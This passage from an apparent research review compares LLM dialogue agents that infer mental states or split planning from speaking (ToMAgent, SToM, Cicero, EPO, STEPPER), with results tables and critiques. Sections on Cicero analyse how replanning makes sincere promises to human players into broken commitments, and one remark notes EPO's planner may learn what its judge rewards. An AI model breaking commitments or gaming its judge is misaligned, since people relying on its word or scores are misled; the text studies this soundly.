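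This is a good argument for a separate inference step, but the reminder also reveals which fact matters. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects using Jev, a model that chooses among given options instead of writing text. On 200 SimpleToM questions about the next action, Jev scored 65.0%. Adding the awareness question without an answer raised this to 80.5%, and adding Jev's answer raised it to 88.5%. A fixed answer of "No" worked just as well, because the main characters in SimpleToM are never aware of the hidden fact. Even adding the opposite of Jev's answer gave 75.5%.

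About two thirds of Jev's improvement therefore came from the question alone. In a real conversation, nobody supplies that question, so the inference role has to identify which of the many things a person may not know is the important one. The reminder experiments don't test this.

### Retests on newer models

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports the same gap in three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly but only 28.9% of those about the next action. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2%. GPT-oss-20B got 3.1% of the judgements right. The exact figures depend on the test method, though. Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.6% on judgement when Gu and colleagues tested it, but 26.2% when Saxena and colleagues did.

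Chung and colleagues tested newer models on part of SimpleToM and pooled the three question types. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 67.0% and GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7%. The lower score is about what a model would get by answering all the awareness questions correctly and 25% of the rest. Neither retest includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap may be smaller for those models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of models with built-in reasoning, but more reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Setting o1 to high reasoning effort raised its score on predicting the next action only from 58.8% to 60.2%.

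Small models in particular seem to have trouble using descriptions of mental states supplied to them. Saxena and colleagues gave their three models correct tables of the characters' mental states for DynToM, a test of how such states change over time. Llama's score rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 35.7% to 42.2%. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 write structured notes on who had observed and believed what, and gave the notes to Qwen3 models of different sizes. The two smallest gained one or two percentage points, while the two largest gained 13 or 14.

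The same study also offers some support for dividing the work between different models. On questions about where a character believes an object to be, o1 scored 83.5% alone and 94.3% with notes written by o3-mini. These notes helped o1 more than its own notes did, although o3-mini was worse than o1 at answering the questions directly.

### How ToMAgent chooses its training examples

Hwang and colleagues built ToMAgent to make mental-state inference useful in conversation. It plays a character in SOTOPIA, using one small backbone model and two calls per turn. The first call writes a mental state, which covers the character's own state of mind and its guesses about the partner's. The second writes the reply with that text in the prompt. Unlike MetaMind, ToMAgent doesn't compare hypotheses or check drafts while it is talking. That happens in advance, when the researchers produce the training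 data:

1. They take a scenario from SOTOPIA-π and the first few turns of a conversation, four at most.
2. The model writes two hypotheses, each covering at least three of beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge. It then writes two possible utterances for each hypothesis, which makes four candidates.
3. The model continues the conversation from each candidate for up to four turns, with a version of Qwen2.5-14B as the partner.
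4. A Gemini model scores both characters' goal completion. The researchers keep every candidate for which the two scores average at least 9 out of 10, or the best one if none does.

Suppose one candidate leads to a score of 10 for the speaker and 6 for the partner, and another leads to a 9 for each. The first is better for the speaker, but its average is 8, so only the second becomes a training example. ToMAgent therefore learns to look for outcomes that suit both sides.

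The researchers then fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce the selected texts. If H is the context, m the mental state and u the utterance, the probability of producing both texts is

P(m, u | H) = P(m | H) · P(u | m, H)

The first factor, P(m | H), is the probability of writing mental state m in context H. The second, P(u | m, H), is the probability of utterance u once m is also in the prompt. Each selected pair gives two training examples, one for each factor. Training minimises −log P(m | H) − log P(u | m, H), which falls as either text becomes more likely.

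This procedure doesn't check whether a hypothesis is true. Hwang and colleagues say they want mental states that help the conversation along, so a mistaken belief about the partner can enter the training data if it leads to a good compromise. The paper is also inconsistent about what H contains, including both characters' private goals in one passage and only the speaker's in another. If the model saw both characters' goals when it wrote the hypotheses, it was trained on guesses that drew on information it wouldn't normally have.

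### The untrained model with and without the step

The comparison closest to pure role division involves no training. Hwang and colleagues ran the same models with one call per turn, and again with an added first call to write down the mental state. All these results come from self-play.

| Model | Scenarios | Goal, plain → with mental states | Relationship, plain → with mental states |
|---|---|---|---|
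| Qwen2.5-3B | All | 5.25 → 5.93 | 0.97 → 1.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All | 7.26 → 7.30 | 2.07 → 2.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 6.11 → 6.67 | 0.27 → 1.20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Hard | 4.96 → 5.27 | 0.18 → 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | 5.26 → 5.86 | 0.58 → 2.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard | 4.22 → 4.80 | −1.59 → −0.52 |
| GPT-5-nano | Hard | 6.24 → 6.67 | 0.77 → 1.51 |

Every score rises, and in six of the seven rows the relationship score rises more than the goal score. Both scales span ten points, so the changes are comparable. Writing down mental states seems to improve how the characters get along more than it helps them reach their goals.

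For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain in goal score comes entirely from the hard scenarios, which account for 70 of the 450 conversations in the full set. The score rose by 0.60 there and by 0.04 overall, which implies a fall of about 0.06 in the rest. Qwen2.5-3B gained more on the easier scenarios, so the results don't establish that the step helps more when a conversation is difficult.

Each score comes from a single run. Hwang and colleagues justify this by the small spread they found across three runs, which averaged 0.13 points for goal scores. The gain of 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B on the full set is well within that spread, while the gains on the hard scenarios exceed it. But there are only 14 hard scenarios, so a different selection could have given different gains. The results are somewhat more credible because all the rows show a change in the same direction.

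Hwang and colleagues rescored the hard conversations for the three open models with Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen judges in addition to GPT-5-mini, and all four gave higher goal scores to the versions with mental states. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gains ranged from 0.53 to 1.07 depending on the judge. But people didn't score the conversations independently. Instead, three raters read GPT-5-mini's explanations for 25 conversations and judged the reasoning about goals valid in 84% of cases. This is a weaker check than independent scoring, because it is easier to agree with a plausible explanation than to reach the same score without seeing it.

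### What the training adds

Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on only the utterances, only the mental states, or both. The version trained only on utterances replies in one call, while the others write a mental state first. The table gives goal scores.

| Version | Qwen 3B, all | Qwen 7B, all | Llama 8B, all | Qwen 3B, hard | Qwen 7B, hard | Llama 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
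| Untrained, with mental states | 5.93 | 7.30 | 6.67 | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on utterances | 6.60 | 7.43 | 6.88 | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on mental states | 6.69 | 7.46 | 6.46 | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
| Trained on both (ToMAgent) | 6.84 | 7.67 | 7.48 | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

A model trained to reply in one call did better than the untrained two-call version on the full set, and about as well on the hard scenarios. A developer who can fine-tune a model could therefore get much of the benefit without a separate inference step before each reply. The step still contributed indirectly, because the model had written a mental state before each utterance in the training data, and some of that information may have carried over into the trained responder.

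ToMAgent beats the version trained on utterances by 0.62 to 0.83 points on the hard scenarios, which is the paper's best evidence for still writing down mental states after training. However, ToMAgent also learned from twice as many examples and writes more text per turn. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on both utterances and mental states was no better than training on mental states alone. Averaged over the four judges, training on both scored 6.00 on the hard scenarios, and training on mental states alone scored 6.05.

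ToMAgent also made better use of long conversations. When the researchers raised the turn limit on the hard scenarios from 5 to 20, ToMAgent's goal score kept rising. The plain model's score fell, apparently because it kept repeating the same argument. The untrained version that wrote down mental states improved slightly, then declined beyond 15 turns.

### When only one speaker has the step

In self-play, both characters use an extra model call to write down mental states before speaking, which a chatbot's user doesn't do. On the hard scenarios, Hwang and colleagues paired their systems with plain partners and reported the speaker's goal score and the average for the two. The partner's score in the table below is calculated from those figures.

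| Speaker | Plain partner | Speaker's goal | Partner's goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 3B with mental states | 3B | 3.85 | 5.77 | 4.81 |
| ToMAgent 3B | 3B | 4.01 | 5.99 | 5.00 |
| Untrained 7B with mental states | 7B | 4.35 | 6.19 | 5.27 |
| ToMAgent 7B | 7B | 4.34 | 6.48 | 5.41 |

The partner scores about two points higher in every row, although it is the same size and has no mental-state step. Two plain 7B models average 5.26 in self-play, so giving one of them the step left the average unchanged and seems to have lowered that speaker's score while raising its partner's. The researchers didn't test a plain speaker in this same set-up, so something else about it could explain part of the difference. But if the step makes a speaker more accommodating, that would explain both the gap between the two scores and the large rise in relationship scores.

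A chatbot that gives way easily may be good for someone who wants emotional support, but giving way is a flaw when the user wants it to negotiate a rent reduction.

Other uses of mental-state prediction may not have this drawback. Zhou and colleagues had a model draft an action, predict how its partner would interpret it and respond, and then revise the draft before each reply. ToMAgent uses this kind of look-ahead only to produce training data. The partner was always plain GPT-4o. Goal scores on the hard scenarios rose for most combinations of models, by up to 18%, but fell for some.

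### What the extra text contains

Hwang and colleagues print one conversation along with the mental states ToMAgent wrote for it. Sophia has written a play and wants a fair price for the rights, while Miles wants to buy them on a limited budget. With the plain model, Sophia asks for $50,000, Miles offers $40,000, she suggests $45,000, and they don't settle. With ToMAgent, they soon agree on a few community showings and congratulate each other on the plan.

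This is friendlier, but in the nine turns shown, nobody names a price or agrees to transfer the rights. Sophia's last mental state still includes the aim "to secure a fair price for the rights", but her next line is about her excitement and capturing the essence of her parents' story. In this example, ToMAgent shows the same gap between inferring a mental state and using it that Gu and colleagues found, even though it was designed to close that gap.

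The mental states also include plans, not just guesses about the partner. Sophia, for example, writes that she plans to propose a mixture of small productions and broader appeal, which is a planner's work. The comparison with the plain model therefore can't show how much of any difference comes from understanding the partner and how much comes from planning before speaking.

The researchers also did not control for the amount of text. They report that ToMAgent generates 251 tokens on average against 204 for the plain model, and conclude that the step adds little computation. But Sophia's five mental states run to about 350 words and her spoken lines to about 150. Either this conversation is unusual or the count leaves out most of the mental-state text. The step also adds about 4.5 seconds per turn on the researchers' hardware, which a user would notice.

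In the *SOTOPIA-TOM* control, structured notes on a character's own plans produced most of the gain. The results suggest that these notes help a character find out what it needs, while notes on other characters' beliefs help it decide what to tell them. With GPT-4o, notes on others' beliefs cut the rate of serious privacy violations to 2.7%, compared with 7.1% for notes on the character's own plans, and led characters to share more of what they should. Notes on their own plans did better at getting characters to ask the right person for missing information, with a score of 0.332 against 0.274.

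The advantage was smaller for a stronger model. GPT-5's combined score rose from 0.526 to 0.605 with a running record of others' beliefs, and to 0.621 with a separate call that analysed the others from scratch each turn. A single prompt that had GPT-5 check its progress and privacy rules step by step, without modelling anyone else, already reached 0.592.

### Keeping several intentions open

ToMAgent commits to one written mental state per turn. Xia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, describe SToM (Stochastic Theory of Mind), which keeps three to five possible intentions for the partner and gives each a probability. After every utterance, it applies Bayes' rule:

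new probability of an intention ∝ probability of the utterance given that intention × old probability

SToM then calculates its confidence as 1 − entropy / log k, where k is the number of intentions. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, so confidence is 0 when all the intentions are equally likely and 1 when only one is possible. The system asks questions when confidence is low and acts on the most likely intention when it is high.

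For example, suppose a buyer considers three possible reasons why someone is selling a chair. The seller first says "I'm moving out on Saturday", which has assumed probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 under the three reasons. The seller then asks "Could you collect it tonight?", which has assumed probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Seller's intention | At the start | After the first remark | After the second |
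|---|---|---|---|
| Get the highest price | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Sell quickly | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Find a careful owner | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Confidence | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.68 |

After the first remark, a quick sale is the seller's most likely intention, but confidence is still low, so the buyer would probably ask when the seller needs the chair gone. A system that committed to one hypothesis might have made a low offer straight away. The arithmetic is exact, but it uses probabilities estimated by a language model, and the true intention may not be on the list.

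Xia and colleagues tested SToM on SOTOPIA with Qwen2.5-7B as the speaker and GPT-4o as both partner and judge.

| Speaker | Goal, all | Overall, all | Goal, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Qwen2.5-7B | 6.71 | 3.13 | 5.90 |
| With SToM | 7.32 | 3.45 | 5.93 |
| Told the partner's true intention | 7.62 | 3.38 | 6.14 |
| Plain GPT-4o | 8.19 | 3.76 | 6.97 |

SToM raised the goal score by 0.61 on the full set but by only 0.03 on the hard set, which had 14 conversations. Even the larger gain isn't clearly due to the division of roles, because Qwen used intentions and probability estimates from GPT-4o, a much stronger model. GPT-4o did even better when it simply played the character itself.

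Xia and colleagues emphasise that SToM beat the version that was told the partner's true intention. They suggest that SToM's overall score was higher because uncertainty encourages the speaker to explore, but its goal score was not higher. On the hard scenarios, knowing the true intention raised the goal score by only 0.24, which may be the more informative result. ToMAgent's untrained mental-state step raised it by 0.60 with the same backbone model, although with a different partner and judge. If perfect knowledge of the partner's intention helps so little, better guesses are unlikely to explain most of ToMAgent's gain. The planning and the more accommodating tone are more likely explanations.

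## How Cicero and EPO let one model plan and another speak

The effect of planning is easier to isolate in a system with a dedicated planner than in ToMAgent, which mixes plans with guesses about the partner. It is easiest to isolate when the planner and the speaker are different models, because researchers can then change one without changing the other.

The best-known early example is Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and its results against human opponents. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then submit orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, so players need help from their rivals, but no rule makes them keep their promises.

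### How Cicero chose its moves

Cicero's planner is a search algorithm, not a prompted language model. It predicts what every player will do by assuming that each one wants a good result but also tends to play as people usually do in that position. The quantity each player is assumed to maximise is

utility of π = expected value of π − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here π is a policy, which gives a probability to every possible set of orders. The anchor policy τ comes from a model trained on human games that uses both the board and the conversation. The KL divergence measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how strongly the search penalizes that departure. At each step of the search, the probability of a set of orders a is proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the expected value of those orders against the other players' predicted moves.

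Suppose England has just sent a friendly message. In this invented example, the anchor now gives a 70% chance that England will retreat and a 30% chance that it will attack, but attacking would be worth 0.02 more to England. The formula puts the chance of an attack at 39% if λ = 0.05 and at 76% if λ = 0.01. The planner therefore uses what people say as evidence without deciding whether they are lying.

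In a real example, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England agreed and asked Cicero to withdraw in return, the planner predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and Cicero began moving its forces away. When England refused, the planner predicted a 90% chance of attack, and Cicero kept its defences. When England demanded that Cicero also abandon two territories, the planner rejected that demand because it would have left Cicero too exposed.

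For its own orders, Cicero picks the set with the highest value of

expected value + 0.003 · log τ(a)

The second term favours moves that a person would be likely to make after saying what Cicero has said, so it gives earlier promises a little weight. If people in Cicero's position would keep a promise 80% of the time and make a particular treacherous move 1% of the time, the second term favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × log 80, or about 0.013. If value is a share of the game's total score, a betrayal that gains more than 1.3 percentage points therefore scores higher overall. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this low weight so that Cicero could deviate from the typical human move when it was a poor one.

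### How the moves became messages

The speaker was a separate language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which Bakhtin and colleagues trained on almost 13 million messages from online games. To let the planner control what the speaker wrote, they gave the speaker an "intent" for every message, which was a set of planned moves for Cicero and the person it was addressing. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the speaker might write a message requesting that support.

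The human messages came without intents, so the researchers had to infer them. They trained another model to predict the moves a conversation implied, using only cases where the players seemed to be telling the truth. They then gave this model each conversation up to the relevant message, followed by an invented agreement, so that the prediction would reflect the message and not a later change of mind. On a small test set, the inferred moves matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

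During play, Cicero's half of the intent was the move it planned to make. For the other player's half, the planner considered only moves the player was fairly likely to make and picked the one best for Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted Cicero's messages to be largely honest and its proposals to be ones the other player might accept.

Experts rated messages for 126 game situations, before any filtering. The table shows the percentage of messages that met each criterion.

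| Information given to the speaker | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Especially good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9 | 76.2 | 20.6 |
| Conversation and board | 84.1 | 83.3 | 29.4 |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3 | 92.9 | 37.3 |

Giving the speaker the intent cut the share of messages that conflicted with the plan from 17% to 7%. Most messages were consistent with the plan even when the speaker never received it, probably because many messages in the game commit a player to very little. A high consistency rate is therefore weak evidence that a speaker is following its plan, unless it is compared with the rate for a speaker that has no plan.

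Several critics then checked each message before Cicero sent it:

- Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a test.
- A check on intent rejected messages that made the planned moves seem less likely. It caught 65% of the messages it was meant to catch and blocked 24% of all messages.
- A check on value reran the planner for each candidate message and rejected those that would hurt Cicero's prospects, for instance by revealing an attack to its victim. Experts preferred the accepted messages to the rejected ones 62% of the time.

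The check on intent let a third of the contradictions through. If contradictions were as rare in its test set as in the 126 rated situations, about four in five of the messages it blocked were harmless.

### Results against human players

Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and it won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. The researchers didn't tell players which games included an AI, and no player wrote anything during the games to suggest they had noticed one.

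Cicero's league results are strong evidence that the whole system worked, but the league games didn't include a version without the speaker or one in which a single model both planned and spoke. Good moves also help a player win at Diplomacy however they negotiate, so we can't tell from the wins how much the messages helped.

### How a sincere promise becomes a broken one

Cicero recomputes its intent every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one. This keeps the plan up to date, but a promise that was true when Cicero sent it can become false if the plan changes.

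Suppose Cicero plays Germany and plans to move a fleet to Sweden. England asks about the move, and the speaker confirms it. The intent filter passes the message because it matches the plan. France then sends a threatening message, the planner runs again, and defending Denmark now looks better. Cicero moves to Denmark while England uses its turn to support a move to Sweden that never happens, even though the planner, speaker and filter all worked as designed.

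The filter can't prevent this because it checks each new message against the current plan, without checking a new plan against old messages. Only the small log τ term does anything like that. The speaker receives the earlier conversation, so it could send England a correction, but nothing in the published design requires it to. A simple remedy would be to check earlier messages whenever the plan changes, then either restore the promised move or have the speaker tell the person affected.

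Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and count it as a broken commitment, even without intent to deceive, because the other player has relied on the promise. They also found human players doing this, including one who agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful, and then moved there.

### Separating Cicero's strategy from its language

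Wongkamjan and colleagues first ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played each other. In every game, three copies could communicate and four couldn't. Depending on the game, the three communicated in ordinary English, sent only messages about game actions, or sent random messages from old games. Between copies of Cicero, sensible messages had no clear advantage over random ones. The best kind of communication added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

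The researchers also ran 24 games between Cicero and people recruited from Diplomacy forums, who knew that some of the players were AIs. Cicero won 20 of them, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers.

To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned moves before negotiating, then looked for suggestions that changed those plans. They detected broken commitments by comparing the moves a player promised with the moves the player made.

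| Sender and receiver | Broken commitments, % of messages | Successful persuasion, % of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5 | 21.1 |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Cicero to person | 0.8 | 10.9 |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6 | 7.0 |

Cicero persuaded people about half as often as human players did. This may be partly because its planner only proposes moves the other player is already likely to make, and proposing a move changes nothing if the player was going to make it anyway.

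Cicero also broke fewer commitments than people did, so replanning didn't make it unusually unreliable. But these rates are rough. Only 51% of the broken commitments the detector flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also couldn't detect betrayals of a general alliance. The results also don't separate promises broken by replanning from contradictory messages that got past the filter.

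People nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, against 7.1% for messages from other people. In a survey after the games, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, while 31% disagreed when asked about other players in general. Cicero's honesty about its next move didn't earn it much trust, and its planner couldn't try to build trust directly. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the planner considered only how a message would affect the current turn, not the relationship between the players.

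### EPO's short strategies

Cicero's planner could only work with legal moves in one game. *EPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model as the planner, which can write any strategy in words. Before each turn, the planner receives the character's goal, the conversation and its own earlier strategies, and writes a new strategy of no more than ten words, such as winning sympathy with a personal story. A separate model, the speaker, receives the same information plus the strategy and writes the reply. The planner was Llama3-8B, and the speaker in the main tests was either GPT-4o or Llama3.1-70B.

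The researchers trained only the planner and left the speaker unchanged. They started with strategies that GPT-4-Turbo had written, then used reinforcement learning. After each practice conversation, GPT-4o received the transcript and the final goal score and listed the strategies that had been critical to success. Each of those earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0. A strategy also gets credit for later rewards:

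R(t) = r(t) + 0.99 · r(t+1) + 0.99² · r(t+2) + …

Training makes each strategy more likely, with a weight equal to its R(t) divided by the highest R(t) in the conversation. If a conversation has five strategies and GPT-4o picks the second and fourth, the weights are as follows.

| Strategy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 1.96 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 |
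| Weight | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0 |

The opening strategy gets almost full credit although GPT-4o didn't pick it, while the fourth, which it did pick, gets about half. This makes sense if early moves set up later ones, but it also rewards a strategy just for coming first. The division also gives the best strategy a weight of 1 whenever GPT-4o picks at least one, whether the conversation succeeded or failed.

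In the final stage, called self-play, two copies of the system talked to each other, and the planner learned from those conversations over several rounds.

### What EPO's planner adds

The table shows goal scores on SOTOPIA when both characters used the same system and GPT-4o was the judge. "Reasoning in one call" is ReAct, in which the speaker writes out its reasoning before replying.

| System | GPT-4o speaking, all | GPT-4o speaking, hard | Llama 70B speaking, all | Llama 70B speaking, hard |
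|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker alone | 8.16 | 6.27 | 7.48 | 4.98 |
| Reasoning in one call | 8.09 | 6.39 | 7.30 | 5.09 |
| Untrained Llama3-8B planner | 8.11 | 6.50 | 8.04 | 5.88 |
| Untrained GPT-4o planner | 8.27 | 6.73 | 8.18 | 6.45 |
| Llama3-8B planner trained on examples | 8.28 | 6.76 | 8.29 | 6.96 |
| With reinforcement learning | 8.58 | 7.20 | 8.35 | 7.07 |
| With self-play as well | 8.84 | 7.78 | 8.53 | 7.48 |

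With GPT-4o as the speaker, most of the gain comes from training the planner. On the hard tasks, the full system scores 1.51 points higher than the speaker alone, but an untrained planner accounts for only 0.23 of those points, and on the full set it doesn't help at all. An untrained planner helps the weaker Llama speaker more, providing over a third of its gain on the hard tasks.

In one case in the row with GPT-4o as planner, GPT-4o also speaks, using a separate call. This setup scores 0.34 points higher than reasoning in one call on the hard tasks and 0.18 higher on the full set. That is some evidence for separating the roles, but the prompts also differ, and every score comes from a single run, with only 50 hard tasks.

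The planner is trained to improve goal completion, and the other dimensions don't always benefit. With GPT-4o speaking on the hard tasks, self-play raised the goal score by 0.58 but left the overall score unchanged at 3.58. Since the overall score is the average of seven dimensions, the other six together must have lost about as much as goal completion gained. GPT-4o also picked the critical strategies in training, so the planner may have learned what this particular judge rewards.

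As with ToMAgent, a character with the trained planner achieved less of its own goal than a partner without it, especially when negotiating or dividing resources. Average goal completion was highest when both sides had the planner. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the partner can work out the character's strategy from the conversation and exploit it.

### Whether the speaker follows EPO's strategy

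EPO lets the speaker override a strategy it judges to be poor, and the researchers don't report how often it does so. But there is good indirect evidence that the strategies affect the replies. The speaker didn't change during training, so the improvement from the untrained planner to the fully trained one must have come through the strategies. Using two models makes this inference possible, because training a single model to plan would also change how it speaks.

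A strategy can influence the speaker without being followed, since the speaker could pick up a friendlier tone from it and still ignore its content. The planner is also likely to produce conflicting strategies, because its instructions require a new one every turn. If the best approach is to keep holding out for a fair price, the planner still has to suggest something else, and the speaker receives both strategies.

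Another experiment casts doubt on the need for two models. The researchers trained a single Llama3-8B to write both the strategy and the reply, and it scored 8.20 on the full set and 6.65 on the hard tasks. When GPT-4o, a much larger model, spoke for a Llama3-8B planner trained on examples, the scores were only about a tenth of a point higher, at 8.28 and 6.76. On ALFWorld, a test of household tasks in a text-based world, the single model completed 61.4% of the familiar kinds of task, against 45.9% for the pair. GPT-4o was poor at these tasks, and good strategies only partly made up for that.

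The researchers didn't train the single model with reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear whether that model would have matched the best version of EPO if they had.

### One model that plans and then speaks

In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) later tested the split between planning and speaking on SOTOPIA. They used Qwen2.5-7B for both, with two calls per turn. The first call produces reasoning and a strategy of 20 to 50 words, which includes what to say, the tone and the intended effect. The second call receives the strategy but not the reasoning, and writes the reply.

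The partner was always plain GPT-4o, so only one side had the planning step. The table gives that side's goal score, averaged over four runs.

| Speaker | All | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Qwen2.5-7B | 6.71 | 5.90 |
| Reasoning in one call | 6.57 | 5.54 |
| Planning and replying in two calls, untrained | 6.74 | 5.91 |
| Two calls, trained to imitate GPT-4o | 8.27 | 7.11 |
| Then reinforcement learning on the reply only | 8.48 | 7.20 |
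| Then reinforcement learning on the strategy only | 8.63 | 7.45 |
| Then reinforcement learning on both | 8.78 | 7.65 |
| Plain GPT-4o | 8.19 | 6.97 |

Without training, dividing the work raised the scores by only 0.03 and 0.01, which is better described as a null result. Wang, Chong and colleagues call it a measurable improvement and take it as support for their framework. This is one of the fairest tests of role division available, because the model, tasks and partner stayed the same. The two-call version did beat reasoning in one call, but only because reasoning in one call made the model worse.

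Training then added about two points on the full set. Some of that gain may depend on having a strategy to train, but other methods scored similarly without a separate planning call. SOTOPIA-RL, which trains a model on its individual replies, scored 8.31 and 7.17. AMPO, which trains a single model to choose how to reason before each reply, scored 8.60 and 7.50, within 0.2 points of the best two-call version.

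Reinforcement learning on the strategy helped more than reinforcement learning on the reply. The researchers think this is because a fixed strategy leaves little room to improve the wording. However, both steps use the same parameters, so training the strategy step could also have made the model a better speaker. EPO rules out this possibility by keeping its speaker frozen.

### Rewarding the speaker for following the plan

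Wang, Chong and colleagues criticise EPO for not checking whether the reply agrees with the strategy, and they made agreement part of their training. For each training example, the model writes eight strategies, and a judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores them. The model then writes eight replies based on the highest-scoring strategy. The judge estimates how far each reply advances the goal, and the variance of those estimates determines the reward:

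- If the variance is above 0.3, each reply earns a reward for progress towards the goal.
- If it is 0.3 or below, each reply earns a reward for following the strategy.

In both cases, the reward is lower if the reply repeats the character's previous one. The threshold is there because the judge's scores are noisy. When the researchers made trivial edits to a conversation, such as adding a space, the variance of the judge's scores reached 0.6. If eight replies get nearly the same goal score, the differences between them may be noise, so the system rewards agreement with the strategy instead.

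Removing the reward for following the strategy lowered the goal score on the hard tasks from 7.63 to 7.50. Removing the reward for progress lowered it to 7.21, and removing the one for a strategy's predicted outcome lowered it to 7.20. Following the strategy therefore seems to matter less than having a good one and making progress, although the test doesn't show how much less often the model followed its strategies without the reward for doing so.

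The paper also shows a conversation with and without this reward. In it, Rafael believes he and Oliver are distant relatives, and Oliver is worried about his privacy. According to the researchers, the version without the reward stalls, with Rafael repeatedly promising to email some basic details. But in the full transcript of the version with the reward, Rafael also promises an email in turn 4 and still hasn't sent it by turn 15. He sticks to his strategy of respecting Oliver's boundaries, but the conversation doesn't get any further.

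### A counselling plan made once per session

The counselling system STEPPER appears to give stronger evidence for planning. Lee, Min and colleagues (*PSY-STEP*, 2026) designed it for cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and question the automatic negative thoughts behind their distress. It runs on one Llama-3.1-8B model with two adapters (small sets of extra parameters). The researchers trained the adapters separately, one for planning and one for speaking.

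A session starts with fixed steps for finding out what is wrong. The planner then chooses a technique and writes an ordered list of typically five to seven actions, such as "explore evidence for thoughts". At each turn, the speaker decides whether to repeat the current action or move on to the next, then writes the reply.

Lee and colleagues compared STEPPER with a version without the planning components. GPT-4o simulated 324 clients and also graded the sessions. The first four rows use a 0-to-6 scale, and the last two use a 1-to-5 scale. Psych8K is the same Llama model without a planner, trained on a different set of counselling dialogues.

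| Measure | GPT-4o | STEPPER without plan | STEPPER with plan | Psych8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal skill | 5.63 | 5.64 | 5.81 | 5.74 |
| Keeping focus | 3.73 | 4.14 | 5.01 | 4.66 |
| Choice of strategy | 2.58 | 3.15 | 4.69 | 4.59 |
| Covering automatic thoughts | 2.49 | 4.08 | 5.36 | 3.77 |
| Client found the session helpful | 3.29 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 3.41 |
| Client found the session hindering (lower is better) | 1.86 | 1.91 | 1.72 | 1.84 |

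Removing the plan from STEPPER lowered its score for choice of strategy by 1.54 points, but its score for interpersonal skill by only 0.17. This is plausible, since a plan should affect what a counsellor does more than how warm they are. In one example, the version without a plan reassures a designer who feels like a failure, while the full version suggests placing the mistake on a scale from minor setback to career-ending disaster.

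However, Psych8K scored 4.59 on choice of strategy without a planner, almost as high as full STEPPER, so an 8B model can evidently choose good strategies without writing a plan first. The version of STEPPER without a plan may do badly because its training dialogues come from counsellors who were following plans, and it has to imitate their replies without the plans that explain them. If so, the comparison shows that STEPPER depends on its plan, but not that counselling systems in general need one.

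Three experts also compared full STEPPER's sessions with those of GPT-4o, Psych8K and another counselling model, and preferred STEPPER's overall. They didn't rate the version without a plan, so the only evidence for the plan itself is GPT-4o's grades of conversations with simulated clients.

Lee and colleagues trained the speaker to follow the plan. They discarded training dialogues that skipped actions or took them out of order, and later trained the speaker to prefer replies that fit the current action. Experts rated the training dialogues 4.89 out of 5 for carrying out the planned actions, but that rating doesn't cover STEPPER's own sessions.

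Following a plan closely also has drawbacks. Simulated clients reported slightly more discomfort with what the counsellor asked of them when STEPPER had a plan (1.79 on the five-point scale) than when it didn't (1.63). Whereas Cicero changes its plan after every message and may break a promise, STEPPER keeps the same plan for the rest of the session and can only repeat a step or move on. If a client who came to talk about work mentions halfway through that their marriage is ending, the remaining actions still concern work. Each simulated client had a single problem written in advance, so STEPPER's plans had little chance to go out of date in the tests.

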